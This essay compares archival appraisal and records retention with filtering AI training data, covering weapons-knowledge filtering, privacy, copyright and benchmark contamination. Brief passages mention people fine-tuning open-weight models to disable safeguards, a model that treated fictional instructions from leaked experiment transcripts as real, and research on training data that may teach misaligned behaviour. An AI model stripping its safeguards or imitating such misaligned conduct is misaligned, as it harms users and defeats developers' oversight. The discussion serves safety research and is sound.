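# Deciding what an AI system should not know: what archival appraisal and records retention can teach

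## What do archivists and AI developers each choose to leave out?

In archival appraisal, archivists judge which records have enough lasting value to keep. They developed the practice as their collections grew, and they often keep only a small part of what they appraise. Developers of large language models, AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and produce new text, now make a choice that looks similar when they decide what a model will learn from. Some remove particular subjects, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, because they want the model to be bad at them.

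### A hospital's files

A record is information that an organisation creates or receives in its work and keeps as evidence of that work. It need not be a document. NHS England's *Records Management Code of Practice* (2021), the rulebook for health records in England, covers clinicians' notes, X-rays, emails, text messages, board minutes and plaster moulds.

A hospital does not keep all its records for ever. A retention schedule states how long it must keep each class of record, when that period begins and what happens when it ends. NHS England's *Appendix II*, which contains the schedule for care records, sets a minimum of eight years for most adult patients' files and 25 years for maternity files. A hospital must keep a child's file until the patient's 25th birthday, or the 26th if the patient was 17 when treatment ended. It must keep cancer records for 30 years from diagnosis, or until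 eight years after the patient's death.

NHS England's *Management of records when the minimum retention period is reached* says that hospitals may never destroy a record automatically when that period ends. Staff must first appraise the record and decide whether to destroy it, keep it longer for a documented reason, or preserve it permanently. They consider, among other things, whether the treatment was pioneering, how often people still request the file, and whether the local archive already holds earlier records in the same series. Archivists have competing theories about which criteria should count. A committee or board then approves the decision. Hospitals typically preserve only 2–5% of records permanently, and they send these to an archive.

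It helps to distinguish appraisal from disposition, though NHS England treats them as near synonyms. Appraisal is the judgement, which the Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines as identifying materials valuable enough for an archive to "accession", or formally take into its holdings. Disposition is what finally happens to the record. It is either destroyed or, as the Society notes under the related term *disposal*, transferred to an archive.

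Individual patients' files seldom go to an archive, but in 2011 staff in West Yorkshire were still transferring files to complete the series from a hospital that had shut in 1995. Such files usually arrive closed, which means that the archive keeps them but bars access for a set period or for certain people. *How to look for... Historical NHS patient records*, a guide from the UK government's National Archives, gives the usual closure period for material about identifiable patients as 100 years. Under their reclosure policy, staff at The National Archives also withdraw records that the public could already order if they find sensitive information inside.

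### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model learns from a training corpus, a body of text or other data. For leading models, the corpus contains an immense number of examples from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work that follows into stages. Developers first clean the raw data, remove duplicates and filter out material they do not want. The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, in which it learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months.

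During pretraining, text passes through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the model makes an error, typically by predicting the wrong next word, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. No one writes this knowledge in directly, and there is no index of where it is stored. Saying that a model "knows" virology means only that it can answer questions and carry out tasks in that field.

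Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. For instance, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Anyone who has the weights can do this, which matters a great deal for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can freely download and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months.

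Another common tool is the classifier, a program here used to score how likely a text is to be about an unwanted subject. A developer picks a threshold and discards every document that scores above it. A classifier can also block a user's question or the model's answer in a finished system.

### Three ways for a model to lack knowledge

The simplest way to keep a model from knowing something is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text on dual-use biology (biology useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes) out of a corpus and trained models on the rest. The models' general abilities did not suffer, but they did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. An archivist does something comparable by declining to acquire a set of records. However, NHS England requires a hospital to destroy files that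 an archive has turned down and the hospital no longer needs, while a web page that a developer leaves out of a corpus stays on the web, where other developers can still collect it.

Developers can instead train a model on everything and try to remove some of the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. The archival counterpart is deaccessioning, which the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Deaccession Policy* defines as permanently removing materials that the archive had already accessioned. When the archive itself starts the process, its staff must first reappraise the materials. Removal is harder to check in a model than on a shelf, where an archivist can see that a box is gone. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the word "unlearning", holds that the resulting model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the data in question. Much of the research published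 as unlearning does something weaker: it makes certain outputs less likely, changes what the model asserts about a person or fact, or trains the model to reply "I don't know".

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes methods that steer harmful knowledge into a designated subset of a model's weights during training, so that a developer can later remove it, much as an archivist can remove a box of records.

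Finally, a developer may leave knowledge in a model but keep the model from giving it to users. The developer can train the model to refuse, put a filter around it, or reserve the full version for vetted customers. This resembles closure in an archive. The 100-year rule keeps a patient's file from the public, but the patient can normally see it, and after the patient's death a personal representative may have limited rights to see it. In both cases the protection depends on someone controlling access. An external filter leaves the weights unchanged, as *Position* stresses, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filter. Refusal training does change the weights, but further fine-tuning can undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, notes that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models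 to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

The distinction between removed and withheld information is less clear than these pairings suggest, as hospital records show. NHS England warns that someone may be able to recover a "deleted" digital record. Where a system cannot delete permanently, staff must take the record out of normal daily use and mark it as dormant. A dormant record is closer to a closed one than to a destroyed one. Much the same is true of information that remains in a model's weights after the model has learned to say "I don't know" about it.

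### Who has made the comparison

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) argued that machine learning needed a specialism devoted to collecting and labelling data, and that archivists had already worked out much of what it would require. They criticised researchers for gathering whatever data was easy to get, which they called "laissez-faire" collection. They contrasted this with the "interventionist" practice of a curatorial archive, which starts from a statement of what it exists to collect.

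Jo and Gebru used the Hoover Archives at Stanford as their example. Its mission statement sets the topics, and a more specific collection policy defines what the archive does and does not seek. Archivists then appraise each set of sources for rarity, authenticity and future value, and may still discard individual private or irrelevant items during processing. The two researchers wanted machine learning to adopt similar mission statements, along with full-time curators, records of what went into a dataset and what came out, and enforceable codes of ethics. An archivist who breaks the profession's code can lose membership of a professional body, but Jo and Gebru found no comparable sanction in machine learning.

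Jo and Gebru tried their proposal on WebText, the corpus behind OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. OpenAI had assembled about 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. WebText had no mission statement, so Jo and Gebru drafted one that openly described it as a web-scraped research corpus with almost no selection. They then drafted a second statement for a companion dataset of American English from people who seldom write online. To build this dataset, collectors would approach community archives, record oral histories and send staff to rural and immigrant neighbourhoods.

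Jo and Gebru acknowledged that curators and documentation cost money, that many datasets serve commercial ends that archives do not share, and that selective collecting gives power to whoever selects. They argued that several layers of review, by several people, still spread that power more widely than leaving the choice to one engineer, and that seems right. But the problem of scale has grown since they wrote. WebText held about 40 gigabytes, and by 2024 an openly documented corpus could be more than a hundred times larger.

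Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, took the comparison further by treating the corpora themselves as informal archives. They set the two side by side on five points:

- **Material.** Archives collect documents and artefacts; corpora collect text.
- **Origins.** Archivists document provenance (where material came from, who made it and through whose hands it passed) and write guides for users. The origins of a corpus may be unknown, because of its size and because its makers paid them little attention.
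- **Sensitive contents.** Archives hold private papers, human remains and colonial collections. Corpora hold private information, copyrighted work and text that demeans social groups.
- **Authority.** An archive gains standing from official status and from historians' use of it. A corpus gains it from academic publications, its creators' reputations and the models that developers train on it.
- **Effect on knowledge.** Archives shape how people understand the past, while corpora shape later datasets and the models built from them.

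Desai and colleagues mainly argue that filtering a corpus is a form of appraisal, and so a judgement about value, even when engineers treat it as a technical chore. Their evidence is fairly strong. Developers often measure a text's "quality" by comparing it with sources such as Wikipedia, and researchers have found that such filters screen out writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas. The makers of C4, a widely used corpus, dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that the list was ineffective at removing harmful language and disproportionately removed text mentioning sexual minorities and text in African American English.

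They also compared what the creators of four well-known corpora had done.

| Corpus | Creators | Language and size | Offensive language | Personal information | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Researchers at OpenAI | English, 0.04 TB | Block list | No mention in public documentation | Trained GPT-2; OpenAI never released it, but others rebuilt it as OpenWebText |
| The Pile | Volunteers who later formed the non-profit EleutherAI | English, 0.8 TB | Mostly documented, with little filtering | No specific measures; creators stressed that all the data were public | Trained many models; came off the web after a copyright complaint, but remains in wide use |
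| ROOTS | BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers from 60 countries | 59 languages, 1.6 TB | Removal of documents with a high share of flagged terms | Removal of email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses | Trained the model BLOOM; large parts are downloadable |
| Dolma | Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | English, 5.4 TB | Classifiers and rules that vary by source | Removal of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses; people can ask for removal | Trained the model OLMo; creators plan updates as removal requests arrive |

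Desai and colleagues also covered quality filters, how well the creators documented their choices, and whether they removed test questions that might inflate a model's scores. Their comparison records no decision to leave out a subject because knowledge of it is dangerous. Jo and Gebru did not focus on such decisions either, although they suggested that a committee should rule on extremist material. Both papers examine who the data represents, who consented to its use, and who has the power to choose. From that standpoint, a gap in a corpus is usually a fault to correct.

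The case for deliberately leaving material out of training data comes mainly from AI safety research. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) assumes that a model's capabilities derive from its corpus, so a developer can try to limit them by filtering the text. The paper reports that most of the companies building the most advanced models already do some basic filtering for safety. The concern behind this work is misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

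## How do archivists decide what to keep and what to destroy?

For much of the twentieth century, archivists disagreed about whether they should be the ones to decide what to keep and what to destroy. Those who accepted the role disagreed about how to judge a record's value. Some judged it by the record's contents, some by the work of the office that produced it, and some by an idea of what a society ought to remember. Archivists who follow different theories will examine different records, and in a different order.

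### Jenkinson's case against selecting

Sir Hilary Jenkinson managed Britain's Public Record Office during the 1940s and into the 1950s, and was the leading authority on record-keeping in the English-speaking world. According to Rock's *Brief history of record management at the National Archives*, he believed that administrators should make the final decision about what to keep, and that archivists should only receive and conserve what they were given.

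Jenkinson valued archives because they were impartial. An official writes a letter to get something done, without a future historian in mind. If an archivist then chooses which letters survive, historians' interests influence what is kept. He knew that the First World War had produced an enormous number of records, but he wanted administrators to decide which to destroy, for their own business reasons, before any archivist became involved.

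The weakness of this policy is that administrators have interests too, and may destroy whatever embarrasses them. It also failed to control the volume of records. Rock writes that paper overwhelmed both the record office and the government departments, and that officials did not know what to do about it. *Reduction of Public Records* noted that administrators in Norway, Poland and the Netherlands already had to work with archivists from the initial selection onwards, as did those in England in some cases.

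### Schellenberg's two kinds of value

Theodore Schellenberg, director of archival management at the US National Archives, thought archivists had to select which records to keep. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), he told them to look for two kinds of value. Records have evidential value if they show how an organisation was set up and how it worked. They have informational value if they contain information about the people, places, events or conditions the organisation dealt with. A soldier's pension file shows little about how the pension office was run, but it may contain a good deal of information about the soldier.

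To find evidential value, an archivist studies the whole agency to learn which offices made decisions, which only carried them out, and which records summarise others. The archivist then keeps records of the agency's origins, policies and main programmes, whether or not anyone has a foreseeable use for them. Archivists can still destroy a great deal this way. At the Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationing in wartime America, staff cut the programme records to less than 1% of the total. Schellenberg would not accept annual reports as substitutes for the original records, because the reports were brief and seldom included anything unfavourable about the agency.

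For informational value it hardly matters who made the record. The bulletin's chapter on the subject, *Informational Values* (1956), sets three tests:

- **Uniqueness.** Does the information exist elsewhere in as full and usable a form?
- **Form.** Does the record pack many facts into little space, and can an outsider read it and find things in it?
- **Importance.** Who would need the information, and for what?

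Schellenberg wanted archivists to assess uniqueness and form before importance, because facts can settle the first two, whereas importance is always partly a guess. Staff applied the uniqueness test to about 100,000 cubic feet of corporate tax returns. They accepted that the returns were useful, but found that commercial publications and other official sources were better for studying the economy or any important company. Census schedules from 1790 to 1880 passed the test even though the government had published the statistics, because printed tables don't help someone trace a family or follow an immigrant group that can be identified only by surname.

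Schellenberg thought exact standards for appraisal were impossible. He also thought complete consistency was undesirable, because if archives judge differently, one may preserve what another throws away.

### Starting before the records

Helen Samuels, the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that archivists were still looking at one institution at a time. No single archive holds all the records of the moon landing, which are spread across the White House, the space agency NASA, its contractors and university laboratories, including the one at MIT that built the guidance system.

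Samuels (1986), in *Who Controls the Past*, proposed a "documentation strategy", a continuing plan to document an activity, an issue or a region. Archivists first define the topic and its dates and boundaries. They find a permanent base for the work and appoint advisers from among the records' creators and users. They then work out what information ought to exist and compare it with what does. Finally, they select records and place them in suitable archives. They can also fill gaps, as the American Institute of Physics did by recording interviews with physicists.

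Samuels also asked archivists to decide openly what they would leave undocumented, because there are too many records for anyone to keep everything. In a strategy for the history of computing, they might cover every first-generation machine but only a few key later ones, and seek little or nothing on the rest.

Samuels's plan depends heavily on the choice of topic. Bailey's *From the Top Down* recounts objections from two other archivists. David Bearman found no method for choosing topics and thought the work would take too many people. Terry Cook expected endless disputes over the choice, and overlapping projects that repeated each other's research. Samuels herself accepted that archivists can choose only by the values of their own time.

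Cook's alternative was macroappraisal, in which archivists judge the function that produced the records before judging the records themselves. The National Archives of Canada began using it in 1991. *Appraisal Methodology* (Cook, 2001) tells archivists to study the relevant laws, budgets, staffing and working procedures, and to rank functions by their influence on government and on Canadian society. Archivists then identify the office mainly responsible for each important function, form a hypothesis about where the best records will be, and only then spot-check files.

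The checking has nine phases. The archivist begins with published material and policy files, then moves on to records held by central and partner agencies, then to essential series such as the census, and then to databases and manuals. The last phases cover case files, the individual files on people or transactions, which the archivist considers first as a series and then as possible exceptions. Records found in earlier phases can make later ones unnecessary. When the National Capital Commission, a federal agency, took land from the front yards of 1,000 homeowners to widen a road, it built up more than 100 metres of case files. It also had one thick file that summarised each owner's situation and compensation, and Cook would normally keep only that file.

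Cook made an exception where case files showed that a programme had worked differently in practice from the way its managers described it, because he wanted researchers to be able to weigh rival accounts against the official one. Library and Archives Canada (LAC) still uses an updated form of the method, according to its *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*. The obvious risk is that archivists may miss good material in an office they have ranked as unimportant. Cook allowed them to keep such material if they found it, but only with a very strong argument.

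### Value, cost and consequences

Boles and Young (1985), in *Exploring the Black Box*, thought that Schellenberg's scheme reflected the legal duties of the US National Archives too closely to suit other archives. In their model, an archivist considers three things: the value of the information, including who created it and who is likely to use it; the cost of storing, organising and conserving the records and helping readers with them; and the consequences of the decision for the archive itself, such as offending a powerful donor or setting an awkward precedent. They warned against adding up scores, because each archive's policy determines how much each consideration matters.

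They illustrated the model with 92 linear feet of letters from the dean's office at the University of Michigan's medical school, dating from 1915 to 1959. The letters documented school policy and medical education. Unexpectedly, they also included a long run of correspondence from doctors selling their practices and small towns looking for a doctor. But between half and two-thirds of the series was routine material, such as requests for catalogues, voucher approvals and travel plans. This was mixed in with the rest, so a reader would have had to search almost letter by letter.

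Weeding at that level is expensive, but the archivists decided that it would save enough storage and staff time to justify the expense, and would make the remaining letters more useful. Graduate students did most of the work, which removed 50 of the 92 feet. Boles and Young devised their model after this appraisal, so the case illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

### Keeping a little of a bulky series

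When a series of records is valuable as a whole but far too large to keep, archivists can save part of it. In statistical sampling, they choose files by a mathematical rule so that the sample reflects the whole series to a known degree of accuracy. In what Schellenberg called special selection, they pick files that seem typical or important.

The US Farm Security Administration had a huge set of files on loans to poor farmers during the Depression. Archivists kept 3% of them by taking every file from typical counties in 134 farming areas, a procedure modelled on statistical sampling. For the National Labor Relations Board, they used special selection, judging each case by its issues, the precedents it set, the public interest it aroused, its economic effect and any strikes that came with it.

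Schellenberg doubted that archivists could often use true statistical samples, because a statistician has to know in advance what the sample is for, and archivists keep records for uses that nobody has thought of yet. A random sample can also easily miss rare files. If a series contains ten extraordinary files and an archivist keeps a random 3% of the whole, the chance of missing all ten is about 74% (0.97¹⁰), so it makes sense to look for exceptional files separately, as Cook does in his final phase. Such a sample is also of little use to someone looking for one particular person, whose file will be gone 97 times out of 100.

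### A hospital's minutes and its appointment slips

One of the 60 hospitals in a national health service might hold its board's minutes and two million appointment slips, each giving the patient's name, the clinic, the date and whether the patient turned up.

An archivist following Schellenberg would almost certainly keep the minutes, because they record decisions and Schellenberg wanted some evidence of how a government worked "in all its numerous and complex parts". The archivist would keep one set and destroy the duplicates. A few of the slips are enough to show how the booking system worked. The rest could be destroyed, since they would probably fail the uniqueness test, because patients' files record the same visits and the hospital has already compiled attendance figures.

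An archivist following Cook would begin with the health service, and might find that the ministry makes all the important decisions while hospital boards carry them out. The archivist would then put the ministry's policy files first and might keep few of the 60 sets of minutes, perhaps only those from hospitals that had real independence or did something unusual. Under Cook's guidelines, few regional records should be kept unless they document something that headquarters records cannot.

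An archivist following Cook would usually destroy the slips too. But suppose the ministry promised every patient an appointment within a month, and a spot check of the slips shows that patients at some clinics waited a year. Cook would keep case records that show this kind of gap between policy and practice, either as a sample or as a complete run from the worst clinics. Schellenberg also allowed for keeping records of abnormal conditions, so an archivist following him might save those slips if somebody noticed them, whereas Cook expects the archivist to look for them.

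An archivist following Schellenberg would almost certainly keep the minutes. One following Cook would be less certain to keep them, but somewhat more likely to keep the slips. Neither would ask whether the slips could hurt anyone, although a slip from a psychiatric or sexual health clinic plainly could.

### The same criteria applied to training text

Informational value applies fairly well to a training corpus. Desai and colleagues observe that the people who build corpora judge text mainly by whether it will improve a model's performance on later tasks. A developer can test whether a source helps by training small models with and without it and comparing them. An archivist can't run a similar test, because the readers who matter may not have been born yet.

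Uniqueness also has a counterpart, but it works differently when the aim is to keep a model ignorant. An archivist who finds the same information in two series can discard one without losing anything, but a developer who finds dangerous instructions in two places has to remove both. Sampling is also a poor way to exclude a subject, because archivists use it to preserve the general pattern of what they throw away. The differences in judgement that Schellenberg welcomed become a problem too. They let a record survive when one archive keeps what another discards, but they also let a dangerous ability survive when one developer trains on what another has filtered out.

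In AI training, the rough equivalent of an archive's cost of keeping a record is compute, the amount of calculation required. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). By that rule, training a model with ten billion weights on a 1,000-token document takes about 60 trillion operations each time the document appears, whatever its subject. An archive's costs vary much more from one record to the next, and they continue for as long as it keeps the record. Still, worthless text in the corpus is like the medical school's routine letters, because it uses up computation that could have gone to something better.

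Macroappraisal suggests that a developer could judge a whole source by its purpose, and leave out a specialist journal without scoring every article. But material also turns up where nobody expects it, as the doctors' letters in the dean's files show. Under a documentation strategy, the developer would start with the abilities a model should have and then find or commission suitable text, which would at least make the gaps deliberate. Boles and Young also considered consequences such as offended donors and awkward precedents. Rough equivalents for a developer are copyright complaints and the habit, which Desai and colleagues describe, of copying how earlier corpora were made.

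Evidential value has no clear counterpart in AI training. A board's minutes are evidence because the board produced them in the course of its work, and Schellenberg warned that records lose much of their meaning when that connection is obscured. Training largely breaks the connection. A model may learn the contents of the minutes, but its weights are not a record that anyone can check to see what the board decided. Developers' records of their own decisions about a corpus would have evidential value in the ordinary archival sense, but that is no reason to put any particular document into the corpus.

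### Destroying for low value, closing for danger

The criteria above mostly measure what people would lose if a record disappeared, or what it costs to keep. They barely cover what someone might do with it. When archivists think a record is dangerous, they usually restrict access to it instead of destroying it.

In one project, the medical school's archive destroyed harmless letters but kept faculty minutes and search committee files that contained candid remarks about named people and could have angered influential doctors. Boles and Young report that the archivists closed these records until 20 years after their creation. The National Archives also kept many of the confidential business returns that American companies had to give the government, because of what they showed about the economy, and restricted access to them for long periods. Cook's general criteria for judging a series include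 completeness, authenticity, uniqueness, extent and physical condition, but not harm.

Archivists and AI developers may reject the same document for unrelated reasons. Schellenberg thought that raw records of chemical and biological laboratory experiments were seldom worth keeping, because scientists could repeat the experiments. Someone concerned about weapons would worry most about experiments that others can repeat.

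Some exceptions come from within appraisal itself. Boles and Young point out that restricting a record makes it less useful and so less valuable, and they regard keeping permanently closed records as "suspect". A record's danger can therefore lead indirectly to its destruction. They also let archivists consider the influence of people mentioned in the records, though only to protect the archive's relationships. Bayeck, Colavizza and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on Using Artificial Intelligence in Archival Appraisal and Selection*, note that the international standard for records management widened its definition of appraisal in 2016 to include risk analysis. The broader definition also covers whether to create a record at all and who should have access to it. It allows archivists to consider harm, but doesn't specify how much harm would justify destroying a valuable record.

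Governments and courts have sometimes ordered records destroyed to protect privacy. For most of the twentieth century, Australia destroyed census forms with people's names on them once it had compiled the statistics, while the United States preserved its own. From 2001, Australians could choose to have their forms kept and closed for 99 years. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada considered the records of a process that compensated former pupils for abuse at residential schools for Indigenous children. The federal government argued that these were government records and so fell under the national archives law. The court disagreed and upheld an order to destroy them after 15 years unless individual claimants chose to preserve their own, because the process had promised them confidentiality. That promise and the claimants' wishes outweighed the records' historical value.

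The hardest case is probably the files that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept on millions of people. Stasi officers began destroying the files as the regime collapsed in 1989, and citizens occupied the Stasi's offices to stop them. Some politicians in both German states then wanted the files destroyed or locked away because they feared revenge against informers and years of bitterness in public life. Civil rights campaigners wanted victims to be able to find out who had spied on them. A 1991 law preserved the files, let people read what the Stasi had written about them, and limited what everyone else could see.

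But in early 1990, before that settlement, a forum of the old parties and the opposition groups had agreed to destroy the Stasi's magnetic data tapes. One fear was that a revived secret police could use them to search quickly for people. Most of the paper files survived. The forum's reasoning is closer to an AI developer's than anything in the theories of appraisal, because its members objected to what a particular user could do with the tapes.

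## On what grounds might an AI system be kept from knowing something?

One reason to keep something from an AI system is that dangerous users might misuse it, but this applies mainly to weapons and cyberattacks. Developers may also leave material out because of people's privacy, copyright, the fairness of tests, the model's own behaviour, or a community's rules about its knowledge. Depending on the reason, they could be justified in removing a whole subject or in doing little more than asking someone first.

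### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) gave that name to the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He listed many kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps an attacker. An attention hazard comes from pointing out information that is already public. Because there are countless ways to do harm, an attacker benefits from learning which ones experts worry about most.

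Pointing out that information is already on the internet does not fully answer a worry about a model knowing it. Suppression can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A developer that published a precise list of the topics it had removed would run a similar risk.

Bostrom only catalogued the hazards, and did not try to weigh them against the benefits of information. Biologists have had to do so in deciding what to publish. In late 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two teams publish their research on bird flu without the full methods, in case someone misused them. A few months later it supported publishing revised versions in full. The long debate over dual-use research suggests three questions to ask of any item:

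- How specific is the harm? Can anyone say who could do what with the item, or is the worry only that the subject sounds dangerous?
- How much does the item add to what people can already find freely?
- Can a developer separate it from its benign uses, or would doctors, students and engineers lose something they need?

### Help with mass-casualty weapons

A single successful attack could kill a great many people, so even a small increase in the number of people able to carry one out would matter. This is the main reason developers give for filtering out a subject altogether. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a corpus and trained a model on the rest. The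 model scored 30.8% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, against 33.7% for a model trained on the full corpus.

Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. The researchers found no significant loss in other subjects. But the unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing, and the result may not carry over to a model with strong knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues also acknowledged that general scientific knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses, and they left open how precisely anyone can separate the two.

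A more basic objection is that a model's knowledge may not help an attacker much, because good exam answers don't make someone competent in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and gave the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

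Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant, and generally got further through the steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

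This is the largest trial of its kind, but it could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The actual rate was much lower, and they calculated that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also ended in August 2025, and developers have released far more capable models since. Participants had struggled to get accurate technical answers for one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues noted that newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. They warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial didn't test how much current models would help a novice, how much any model would help a trained biologist, or what might happen if a model could run laboratory equipment itself. It also didn't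 include a filtered model, so it can't show what filtering would have changed. For now, the case for excluding this material depends more on the size of the possible harm than on any demonstrated increase in what novices can do.

### Help with cyberattack

A model that can find a flaw in a program can help an intruder break in or help the program's owner repair the flaw first. The harm can be specific to a particular version of a particular product. Separating benign uses from harmful ones is much harder here than with weapons, because the underlying skill is programming, one of the main things people want from these models. Developers therefore tend to leave the knowledge in and restrict what users can do with it.

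Security researchers also keep some information closed for a limited time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the supplier 90 days to produce a fix before publishing the details. The details become less dangerous as people install the fix, but they remain useful to anyone who writes or teaches about software. This is a good reason to withhold a particular flaw for a few months, but it does little to justify leaving computer security out of a model's training.

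Opponents of exclusion also argue that it hurts defenders most, because defenders have to find every serious flaw in a system, while an attacker needs only one and can look for it with another developer's model. This argument is strong where defenders can act quickly on what they learn, but weaker for a hospital or a water company that takes months to update its systems.

### Private facts about people

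Someone who describes an illness on a small web forum has not agreed to let a machine repeat the description to strangers. Repeating it can harm an identifiable person even if every word was public. A model may also reveal something new by connecting facts that were scattered over many pages.

Developers mostly deal with personal information in training data by removing text strings that look like personal details, as was done for ROOTS and Dolma. Such rules miss a sentence that reveals a neighbour's diagnosis without giving a phone number. The documentation for a small language model, *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), acknowledges that web corpora can contain personal material even after filtering.

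Broader rules would remove more private information, but they would also remove biography, court reporting and journalism about the powerful. Voters may need to know about a politician's secret debts, even though they are private. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a Spanish man could have Google remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts from searches for his name, even though the newspaper could leave the notices online. This compromise kept the information available but made it harder to find. A developer can't easily do the same inside a model, which has no index entry to delete.

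### Works used without permission

Writers, artists and publishers object that developers copied their work without asking and now sell products that may compete with it. Courts have not settled when the law requires permission. Some rights holders sell licences, some mark their sites as off limits to web crawlers, and some complain afterwards, as happened with The Pile. Licences can also restrict how others use a work. For example, according to the documentation for *L20-Edu-135M*, any release must preserve the terms and attribution of each source.

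When a work is excluded on copyright grounds, the alleged wrong is taking it, and keeping it from a model makes nobody safer. Copyright protects an author's expression, not the underlying facts, and a model can still learn the plot of an excluded novel from its reviews. The three questions about dangerous information have little bearing here. If the author agrees to a price, the objection disappears and the text can go into the corpus unchanged.

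Archivists are often in this position, because they hold letters that they may show to readers but may not publish. They usually seek permission to publish rather than destroy the letters. But a permission-only corpus will favour old works and the publishers that find it worthwhile to negotiate.

### Answers to the tests

Bostrom noted that people accept some kinds of ignorance without argument. Jurors should not read about the case beforehand, and patients in a drug trial should not know who received the placebo. There is a similar reason to keep test answers from an AI model. Developers and researchers judge models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. A model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

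For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, the developers searched their training data for text that overlapped with benchmark questions. They removed 88,625 documents, which made up at most 0.026% of any one type of data. The search could not find paraphrased or translated questions.

Ordinary quality filters can make benchmark contamination worse, because benchmark questions tend to look like good educational text. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 benchmark documents into nearly 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four quality filters. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of a corpus, any benchmark document that is kept makes up about 20 times as large a share of what remains.

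A canary string is a long, unique code that researchers put in a document so that developers can recognise the document and leave it out of training data. The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large benchmark, and others then used the same code in their own benchmarks and in articles about testing. A canary string works only if developers look for it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists several leading models that could recite the BIG-bench code, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

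*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* took the recitation as a sign that Google had probably trained on a wide range of benchmark data. But a model could have learned the code from an article that contained no test questions. A Google employee replied that the company searches for the questions themselves, which also catches copies that have lost their code. Searching for both the questions and the code would be better than searching for either alone, because the code can flag a document that discusses a test without quoting it exactly.

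The obvious alternative is to replace the test, as a school does when an exam paper leaks. New or secret questions probably protect the test better, but they make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, so there is still some reason to keep old questions out of the training data.

### Writing about AI misbehaviour

Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4 that research material in training data can affect a model's behavior as well as its test scores. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts of an experiment in which they gave an earlier Claude model fictional instructions, such as to play down concerns about animal welfare. The transcripts got into Opus 4's pretraining data without the text explaining that the instructions were fictional. Early versions of the model sometimes referred to such instructions as though someone had really given them.

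An archivist would recognise the mistake, because the transcripts had become separated from the papers that explained them. Anthropic fixed most of the problem with further training and thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly. But it could no longer rely on tests related to the experiment. It also began adding canary strings to the transcripts it published.

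The larger worry is that a model will imitate what it reads about AI. Bostrom would call this a template hazard, the risk posed by a bad role model. The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), raised it in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. The internet is full of stories and research papers about misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

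In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on text that differed in its coverage of AI. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus machine-written material, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

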